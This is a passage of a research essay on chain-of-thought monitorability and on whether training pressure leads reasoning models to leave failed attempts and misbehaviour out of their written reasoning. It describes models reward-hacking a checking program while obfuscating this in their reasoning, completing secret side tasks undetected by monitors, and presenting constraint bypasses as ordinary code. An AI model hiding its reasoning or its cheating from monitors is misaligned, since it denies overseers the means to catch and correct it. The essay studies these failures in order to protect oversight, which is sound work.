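But a developer could also detect the result much more easily. Suppose that 60% of a model's traces contain a failed branch and that accidental grading lowers this to 55%. In samples of 2,000 traces from each version of the model, that is a drop from about 1,200 to 1,100, too large to be a likely product of chance. If mentions of power-seeking fell from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same samples would contain about two mentions and one. (All these percentages are invented.)

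According to Redwood Research's description, OpenAI's tests did not count failed branches. A stable monitorability score is weak evidence that failed branches remained, because the score doesn't measure whether the model rejected other candidates.

Ordinary rewards also partly protect useful failed branches. Announcing that it wants power doesn't help a model earn reward, so even a slight penalty could eliminate such announcements. A failed branch that helps the model find the right answer is still rewarded in every attempt that the affected grader doesn't score, which was 98.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. We therefore expect an accident of this size to remove mostly the failed branches that the model didn't need.

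### Anthropic's accidental grading

At Anthropic, the exposure affected a larger share of training. Anthropic writes in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error let the code that computes rewards read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which are trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

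Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. One test of that ability, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task alongside its main one. Among transcripts with long chains of thought, the share in which the model completed the side task undetected rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for this one. Nothing links this increase to the error in particular.

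The 8% and OpenAI's 1.5% are not directly comparable. Both describe how often the program or model computing the reward had access to the reasoning, not how much the reasoning changed the reward. Access would make no difference if a program only compared the final answer with the correct one, but it might well change the reward from a preference model.

Anthropic had made this kind of mistake before. Redwood Research reports that a separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to oversight, concentrated near the end of training. It also reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to oversight, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure. OpenAI's disclosure came after that post, so even well-informed outsiders can't be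 sure which models were never accidentally graded on their reasoning.

The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests inspecting the exact input to the reward function for 100 random samples. If 8% of all samples are exposed, the chance that a random 100 will include at least one exposed sample is above 99.9%. If only 0.01% are exposed, the chance is about 1%. A developer can also test for exposure automatically by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes. Similarly, a developer could test whether a grader penalizes failed branches by deleting them from a set of traces and checking whether the scores go up.

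### What Anthropic says about reasoning that isn't written down

Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. It claims more narrowly that if Mythos Preview's written reasoning leaves out some piece of information, the model probably isn't using the text to reason about that information step by step. Any use of the information would then have to happen within single forward passes, which limits how sophisticated it can be.

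The main evidence comes from mathematics problems, where replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase did not make it worse at solving them. The model therefore doesn't seem to store anything important in the exact wording. It also gets some benefit from filler tokens, but Anthropic considers this a much weaker kind of reasoning.

If this is right, Mythos Preview could still hide a short or parallel search by writing down only the candidate that works, and the paraphrase test wouldn't detect it. But the model shouldn't be able to hide a long search in which each attempt depends on how the last one failed.

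### What developers of open models disclose

Developers who publicly release their models' weights tend to publish more about training. The table shows what several of them have disclosed about pressure on the chain of thought.

| Model | Selection of reasoning examples | Rewards that may affect the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Filtered and rewritten for readability | Reward for using one language, and a safety grader that read the reasoning |
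| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Left out guesswork, incomprehensible text and reasoning that didn't match the answer | Unclear whether preference graders saw the reasoning |
| MiniMax-M1 | Few details | Heavy training of the reasoning against a reward model |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Examples of helpful, harmless and honest responses | Strong length penalty, and unclear whether the preference grader saw the reasoning |
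| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | Outputs of three specialized models, combined into one | Unclear |
| Llama Nemotron (Nvidia) | Long chains of thought and tasks without reasoning | Rewards for accuracy and format, and unclear whether the later preference grader saw the reasoning |

Alibaba's filter may have removed reasoning traces that contain failed attempts. A trace that tries four numbers until one works could count as guesswork, though the filter may have targeted only unsupported answers. If it did remove trial and error, the model would have started reinforcement learning having seen fewer examples of it, and the later training on difficult problems could have brought it back.

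Moonshot's length penalty limited Kimi K2's reasoning to about a paragraph at most, which left little room for written failed attempts. MiniMax's reward model, by contrast, gave higher scores to longer reasoning. M1 learned to exploit this by writing more, so the company had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly during training. A model rewarded for length may write failed attempts it doesn't need.

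These disclosures describe the training but not how it affected search. DeepSeek tested its language reward on a smaller model but reported the effect on performance, not on search. Since the models also differ in size, data and much else, we can't infer the effect of any one practice by comparing their traces.

### Training the answer can change the reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't fully protect it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty on the answer can also affect the reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* calls this feedback spillover and demonstrates it in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

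In the simplest experiment, the model read descriptions of objects, along with whether each one activated a detector, and then had to predict whether a new object would. It lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. The researchers never penalized the word in the chain of thought, but in some runs it disappeared there too.

The second experiment was closer to cheating in a real coding task. The model had to calculate the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had altered the target number so that the correct answer would fail. The model could pass only by reading the target from the program's code or changing the program to accept any answer.

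When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the model almost stopped using it in its reasoning but passed the check as often as before. It typically used "the answer" for the target instead. A person reading the reasoning could still understand the substitute, as with the multiplication signs in Skaf and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers then replaced the word penalty with a language model that judged whether the model being trained had admitted in its output to reading the checking program's code. They showed the judge the model's explanations but not its commands or chain of thought. Early in training, the model openly mentioned in its reasoning that it had read the code. Later it tried the problem again without mentioning the code. The judge's score for such admissions in the chain of thought fell from about 0.32 to 0.13 over 10,000 episodes.

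The model passed 82.6% of the time with the judge penalty and 93.8% without it. In a longer run of 40,000 episodes, the score for admissions fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, so the gap may shrink with more training. These runs are very short by commercial standards. If we assume an average of 1,000 tokens per episode, 10,000 episodes would total 10 million tokens, a fifteenth of the amount in the corrected power-seeking example.

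The researchers suggest two mechanisms. First, a model trained to write safe-looking answers may learn to make everything it writes look safe. Second, a model's answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it, so reasoning that avoids a subject makes the answer more likely to avoid it too. When such an answer earns more reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

The update to the model's weights shows how this happens. In the simple form of reinforcement learning used here, it is proportional to

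$$(r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{penalty}})\,(g_{\text{reasoning}} + g_{\text{answer}})$$

where each *r* is a part of the reward and each *g* is the change in weights that would make that part of the text more likely. Multiplying this out gives a term $r_{\text{penalty}} \times g_{\text{reasoning}}$, which applies the penalty to the chain of thought even though the grader never saw it. The researchers propose dropping this term. That would still leave the first mechanism, since changing the weights to improve the answer can also change how the model reasons. They also tried using one model for the reasoning and another for the answer, which sometimes preserved the word "detector", but with a lot of variation between runs.

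These results may not generalize far, because the cheat took little or no reasoning, each experiment used a single task, and the researchers designed the penalties to produce hiding. In the comments on the note, other researchers suggested that a larger model might separate its reasoning from its answer more clearly, which would reduce the spillover. The title of a later paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, makes the same basic claim as the note.

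People generally want a final answer without false starts, and a developer who rewards such answers might unintentionally teach the model, through spillover, to leave false starts out of its reasoning too. No experiment seems to have tested this. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning habits could move into the answer when the thinking section was empty, which is further evidence that models don't keep the two fully separate. But here too, the task reward would partly protect the failed branches that a model needs.

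Redwood Research suspects that this kind of pressure affects Claude models more than the accidents did. One of its researchers guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering. He thinks the training mostly makes them write out less unnecessary reasoning, and doesn't make them much better at doing hard reasoning without writing it down. If he is right, unnecessary failed attempts would disappear first.

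Another indirect route is training new models on transcripts from older ones, which developers often do. The new models can learn to leave out of their reasoning what the older models left out. Anthropic used such transcripts early in training Mythos Preview and filtered some of them with programs that could read the reasoning. It traces the transcripts' lineage back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

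A KL penalty might also make a model's reasoning less accurate about what it does. This penalty is meant to keep a model close to its starting point, and it reduces reward when the model's word probabilities drift from those it started with. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs, one with the penalty and one without, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with the penalty gave reasoning that didn't match its cheating, while the other model's reasoning did match. The comparison is preliminary and includes only one run of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

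### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also leaves the chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than Sol does. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap mostly closed.

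The gap remained in some tests. When a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer to a health question, its reasoning often gave what looked like an independent justification. In one set of coding tasks, Sol described its workaround more explicitly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its own as a normal way to organize code. OpenAI doesn't treat this wording as proof of deliberate hiding.

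The same coding tasks show a problem with using monitorability scores to study failed branches. Sol sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut and then undid it. The monitor mistook some of these honest solutions for cheating, which lowered Sol's score. A model that left abandoned shortcuts out of its reasoning would avoid these false alarms and could score higher, even though readers would know less about what it had tried.

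Astra is also much better at controlling its reasoning on request. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI asked it which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else, Astra described a sunlit desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly. That question mainly tests memory, so Astra may not have needed to work anything out.

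Astra's abilities without a chain of thought are more relevant to hidden search. OpenAI found that the range of tasks it can do this way had grown greatly, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, which leaves no room to reason in the output. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can handle this way may now be about ten times as long, measured by how long they take a person. Astra may therefore no longer need written trial and error on some problems where earlier models did, but these results don't show whether it guesses better or searches in its activations.

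There is less evidence of encoded reasoning. OpenAI found that when a task required reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to hide it inside ordinary, unrelated text. If that also holds for trial and error, Astra should still have to write out long searches in a recognizable form. But OpenAI was testing for concealed misbehavior, and nobody has reported checking Astra's activations for ordinary candidates that it rejected without writing them down.

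OpenAI has not identified what in Astra's training caused the change and is still investigating. It is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, so Astra is not a known case of penalized reasoning. Unlike in earlier models, Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. This increase was correlated with its growing ability to work without a chain of thought.

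According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), safety experts were alarmed by Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which run text through the same layers more than once. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further until models' reasoning became completely opaque, not that it necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain the change in control over the reasoning, but this leaves open whether architecture contributed to what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

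OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and studies what affects it.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes an agreement under which six people from the evaluation organization Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will have access to training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. They will publish one report on training incentives and another that covers whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its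 developers. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. They are assigned to look for subversion, so even a thorough investigation might not reveal what happened to ordinary trial and error.

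## Can reasoning be made shorter or tidier without hiding the search?

Some researchers who want models to reason safely have advised developers to grade the steps in the chain of thought, while others have advised leaving it alone.

### The dispute over process supervision

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) for grading each step of a model's reasoning. A model rewarded for each approved step has to follow a method that people endorse, whereas one rewarded only for its answers can reach them by bad reasoning and may learn to exploit whatever the reward measures. They called step-by-step grading, or process supervision, "inherently safer", and it also worked better in their tests. They trained one grader on about 800,000 human labels for single steps and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 100 solutions to each of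 234 problems from recent exams. The step grader's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the answer grader's 63.8%.

But neither grader trained the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment couldn't show how a model's reasoning changes when a grader rewards it.

Their labeling was fairly lenient toward failed attempts. A step was negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was correct but made no progress, like "8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, which is too low". The best scoring method treated neutral steps as good and multiplied the probabilities that each step was good, which lowers the scores of long solutions. If every step gets 0.98, a solution with three steps scores 0.94 and one with twelve scores 0.78. As a training reward, this score would favor leaving out failed branches even if the grader marked none of their steps as negative.

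Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give a newer version of the argument from Google DeepMind. They worry about plans in which an early step sets up a later reward in a way no overseer notices. Their method trains each step only on its own reward:

$$r = r^I + r^A$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome, so a step gets no extra reward for being part of a plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

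In one test of MONA, on encoded reasoning, a Gemini model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helped predict how the loan would perform, but a monitor checked the rewritten text for references to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, even with a reward for each step, taught the model to encode the nationality in the rewritten text and use it in the decision. MONA did not, because the rewriting step received no reward for a better decision later. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, there was no longer an output reward for the text reward to conflict with.

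This kind of approval should also reward a sensible attempt that fails as much as one that works, because an overseer without hindsight has to judge a candidate by whether it was worth trying. This is an inference from the method's design, since the language-model tests had only two steps per task and didn't grade individual lines of reasoning. However, a model trained this way won't learn very good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems.

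People use the chain of thought to inspect how a model reached its output, which is a reason to leave it alone during training. OpenAI argues that reinforcement learning on outcomes teaches a model to treat its chain of thought as a private space where no thought is punished, so the model has no reason to disguise anything there. A grader that punishes some thoughts creates a reason to disguise them, as OpenAI's penalized coding agent showed. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi proposes the rule that developers should train on what a model produces and never on the technique they use to inspect how it got there.

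The rule against optimizing the chain of thought is hard to follow completely. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use a monitor to find and fix exploitable training tasks may put selection pressure on the chain of thought over several training runs, because the exploits that survive are the ones the monitor missed. A developer who chose between training recipes by how tidy the traces looked would similarly select against failed attempts, even without a penalty in the reward. Following the rule also doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, agrees that developers probably shouldn't optimize against the chain of thought, but warns that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could keep its deception out of the text anyway.

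Some researchers have worked on both sides. Bowen Baker worked on *Let's Verify Step by Step* and later led OpenAI's experiment on penalizing a coding agent's reasoning. Rohin Shah is a senior author of both *MONA* and the position paper on monitorability. In its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. But it adds that future research may show process supervision to be the correct approach even if it degrades monitorability.

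Process supervision is harder to justify for failed attempts than for misbehavior. Its advocates wanted to remove steps that people wouldn't endorse, but most people would endorse trying a reasonable candidate and dropping it when it fails. Developers would remove such attempts mostly to lower costs and make the reasoning easier to read, and they can partly achieve both in other ways.

### Summaries for users

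If long reasoning is tedious to read, a second model can summarize it. The reasoning model can then write as much as the task requires, and its developer can still read the full text. This saves no money, since the developer pays for both the reasoning and the summary.

A summary doesn't affect how the model learns to reason as long as the summary stays out of training. If raters see the summary and their ratings feed into the reward, reasoning that produces a pleasant summary will get a higher reward, and the raters' preference for tidy text will again shape the reasoning indirectly.

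Outsiders lose the most information when reasoning is summarized. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys ways to oversee models while they run, reports that OpenAI gives its customers summaries and a count of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself. If a three-line summary comes with a count of 10,000 tokens, a customer can tell that the model did a lot more than the summary describes, but not whether it was trying candidate answers or repeating itself. A summarizer could keep some of this information by adding a short line such as "tried three sums first, all failed".

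Neither the position paper on monitorability nor the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing the full text of a model's reasoning. As a compromise, thezvi suggests that the summarizer show the full text whenever it is safe, and otherwise say that it isn't and give what information it can. That deals with offensive or dangerous content, but readers who dislike long traces would still need a summary.

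### Length caps

A length cap that doesn't reward brevity below the limit saves money on the longest traces without affecting the rest, but it does little to make traces easier to read.

A token cap puts more pressure on search when the model needs to try more candidates. Suppose each failed branch takes 500 tokens, the successful one takes 1,000, and the cap is 4,000. The model then has room for seven candidates. If each has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others, the model finds a solution within the cap 99% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, it does so only 52% of the time, and it would need room for 44 candidates, or 22,500 tokens, to reach 99%. The same cap therefore has almost no effect on the easier problems but puts strong pressure on the model to hide or drop its search on the harder ones.

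Developers could base the cap on the length of correct, unpenalized traces from the hardest problems they care about, or set different caps for different kinds of task.

### Cutting only what follows a verified answer

Much of the waste that Cheng and colleagues found comes after the model has its answer. Cutting that text would save money and reading time while keeping the failed branches that led to the answer.

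No published experiment seems to have trained a model with a penalty only on the text that follows the first appearance of the right answer and one check. The developer can identify that text during training because they know the right answer. The model doesn't know which of its answers are right, so it would probably learn to stop soon after any answer. In a made-up example where its first answer is wrong 10% of the time and rechecking corrects half of those errors, stopping early would lower accuracy by 5 percentage points. The model could also avoid the penalty by not stating an answer until it had finished rechecking, which would make the trace harder to follow but no shorter.

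A developer can avoid both problems by cutting the reasoning short when the model is in use instead of during training, as Boppana and colleagues did with their probe. The model then can't learn to hide anything in response, though a badly calibrated probe could still stop a search too early.

### Supervising only part of the reasoning

Another option is to let the model search freely in one section and grade only a clean write-up that follows. Readers can skip to the write-up, but the output is longer. Skaf and colleagues' models often moved reasoning out of the section where it was penalized, so a penalty on the write-up should push failed attempts into the search section, where a monitor would look for them.

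Feedback spillover could still carry the preference for clean text from the write-up into the search. Daniel Kokotajlo's Face+Shoggoth proposal is meant to prevent this. One model reasons and another writes what people see, so that training for appearance affects only the second. A paraphraser between them would make it harder to hide messages in the exact wording. thezvi roughly agrees with objections to the proposal, and a similar split gave inconsistent results in the spillover experiments.

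A developer can also penalize false statements and invalid inferences anywhere in the reasoning, but not honest failed attempts. Kaufmann and colleagues call this kind of reward "aligned." It would suit a developer who wants sound reasoning, but it doesn't reduce the cost of generating that reasoning, and it needs a better grader than many now available.

### Designs that push reasoning into text

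Karthik, Liza and Mariia, supervised by researchers at Geodesic Research, want models to write down more of their reasoning rather than tidy it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes their design, which gives models less room to compute silently. An ordinary transformer runs through all its layers even when the next word is easy to predict, and it can use the spare computation to prepare for later words. Their design adds an exit at every fifth layer, where the model can stop, pass its current state directly to the output and write the next token.

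Training has two stages. The model first learns to stop at an early layer when that layer's prediction is already close to the final layer's. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and penalizes the average number of layers used. Only the first stage is finished, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. The table shows results on 50 grade-school math questions, with coherence rated out of 10 by GPT-5.

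| Setting | Tokens that exit early | Average layers saved | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most eager to exit | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| Chosen for further work | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
| Least eager to exit | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |

At the chosen setting, the model skips fewer than two of its 28 layers per token on average, and more than half of its tokens still use all 28. The design lowers the average amount of hidden computation but not the maximum depth of a single pass, since any token can still use every layer. When the model skipped many more layers, its text became nearly incoherent.

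Karthik and colleagues have not yet tested whether the design makes reasoning easier to monitor. They acknowledge that a model might write filler that resembles reasoning while it computes, and they plan to replace parts of the text to see whether the answer changes. Even if the method works, it would make traces longer and would not stop a model from encoding its search. It could still be useful alongside a cap that discourages written search, because it could make hidden search a less convenient alternative.

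### The monitorability tax

All of these options have drawbacks compared with training for the shortest text that gets the answer right. *CoT Monitoring* calls the drawbacks of keeping reasoning readable a monitorability tax.

Nobody has published a general figure for its size. OpenAI calls the loss of capability small when a smaller model that reasons for longer replaces a large one. But its comparison covers only math, science and coding, and leaves out the time users spend waiting. Karthik and colleagues doubt that small models are a good solution, because improving a model through reinforcement learning takes much more compute than improving it through larger-scale pretraining.

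On MATH-500, the original Qwen3-8B wrote about five times as many tokens as a version trained with a group length penalty and about two and a half times as many as a version trained with a hard budget. All three had nearly the same accuracy. As a rough estimate, a developer who refused any length pressure would pay up to five times as much for reasoning on such problems as one who used the group penalty, and a developer who accepted only a hard budget would pay about twice as much. On problems that need search, training might not produce a cheaper model with similar accuracy.

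Capability and monitorability don't trade off at a fixed rate either. Xiong and colleagues found only a weak and variable relationship between the two. In one small model, training on instruction-following data made the reasoning highly monitorable but substantially worsened performance. Making reasoning more monitorable can therefore reduce performance a lot, or sometimes not at all.

Some of the extra reasoning can wait until someone needs the information. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, and reading the chains of thought it wrote in response, improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Reading only the follow-up answers helped less. A developer could use the same method to ask which candidates the model had considered and rejected. OpenAI's results are preliminary and don't cover this use, and a model might well invent a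 plausible list.

thezvi argues that companies should often want to pay the tax for selfish reasons, since making an important task 10% more reliable can be worth several times the compute. He also thinks the danger is not yet acute enough to justify large extra costs purely for monitoring. Part of the benefit goes to people outside the company, so each company has a reason to pay too little. Kokotajlo expects companies will eventually have to choose between readable reasoning and keeping up with competitors, unless they coordinate.

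Proposals for such coordination so far mainly involve disclosure and restraint. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. Under Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, companies would report regularly, with outside verification, how much reasoning their architectures could allow outside the text. To cover failed attempts, developers would also have to report how often their models write them, because scores like those in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* don't measure this.

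### When is a penalty on failed branches defensible?

Penalizing failed attempts seems reasonable when the model doesn't need them to reach the answer and nobody needs to read them. Grade-school arithmetic and recall questions are good candidates. Before training, the developer can check the first condition by preventing the unpenalized model from backtracking and measuring its accuracy on the hardest problems in the set.

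The penalty looks much harder to defend on tasks such as hard Sudoku or debugging, where each attempt depends on the result of the last one, so penalizing failed attempts conflicts with rewarding a right answer. A developer who has to save tokens on these tasks would do better to reward short notes on what failed and why, like those in Beresnev and colleagues' recovery training.

Hidden trial and error is hard to detect when the search is shallow. A strong model may be able to test a few candidates in its activations, so its accuracy would hold after the penalty even if it were still searching without writing it down. This hardly matters for a number puzzle, but a coding agent's record of a cheat it considered and rejected is worth keeping, even if the agent could work without writing it.

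Penalizing failed branches on arithmetic may also change what the model writes on harder tasks. Skaf and colleagues penalized a model for writing certain names, and it learned to avoid other names that had never been penalized. A developer who penalizes failed branches only on arithmetic should therefore keep counting them on the harder tasks too, and compare the count with an unpenalized copy's.
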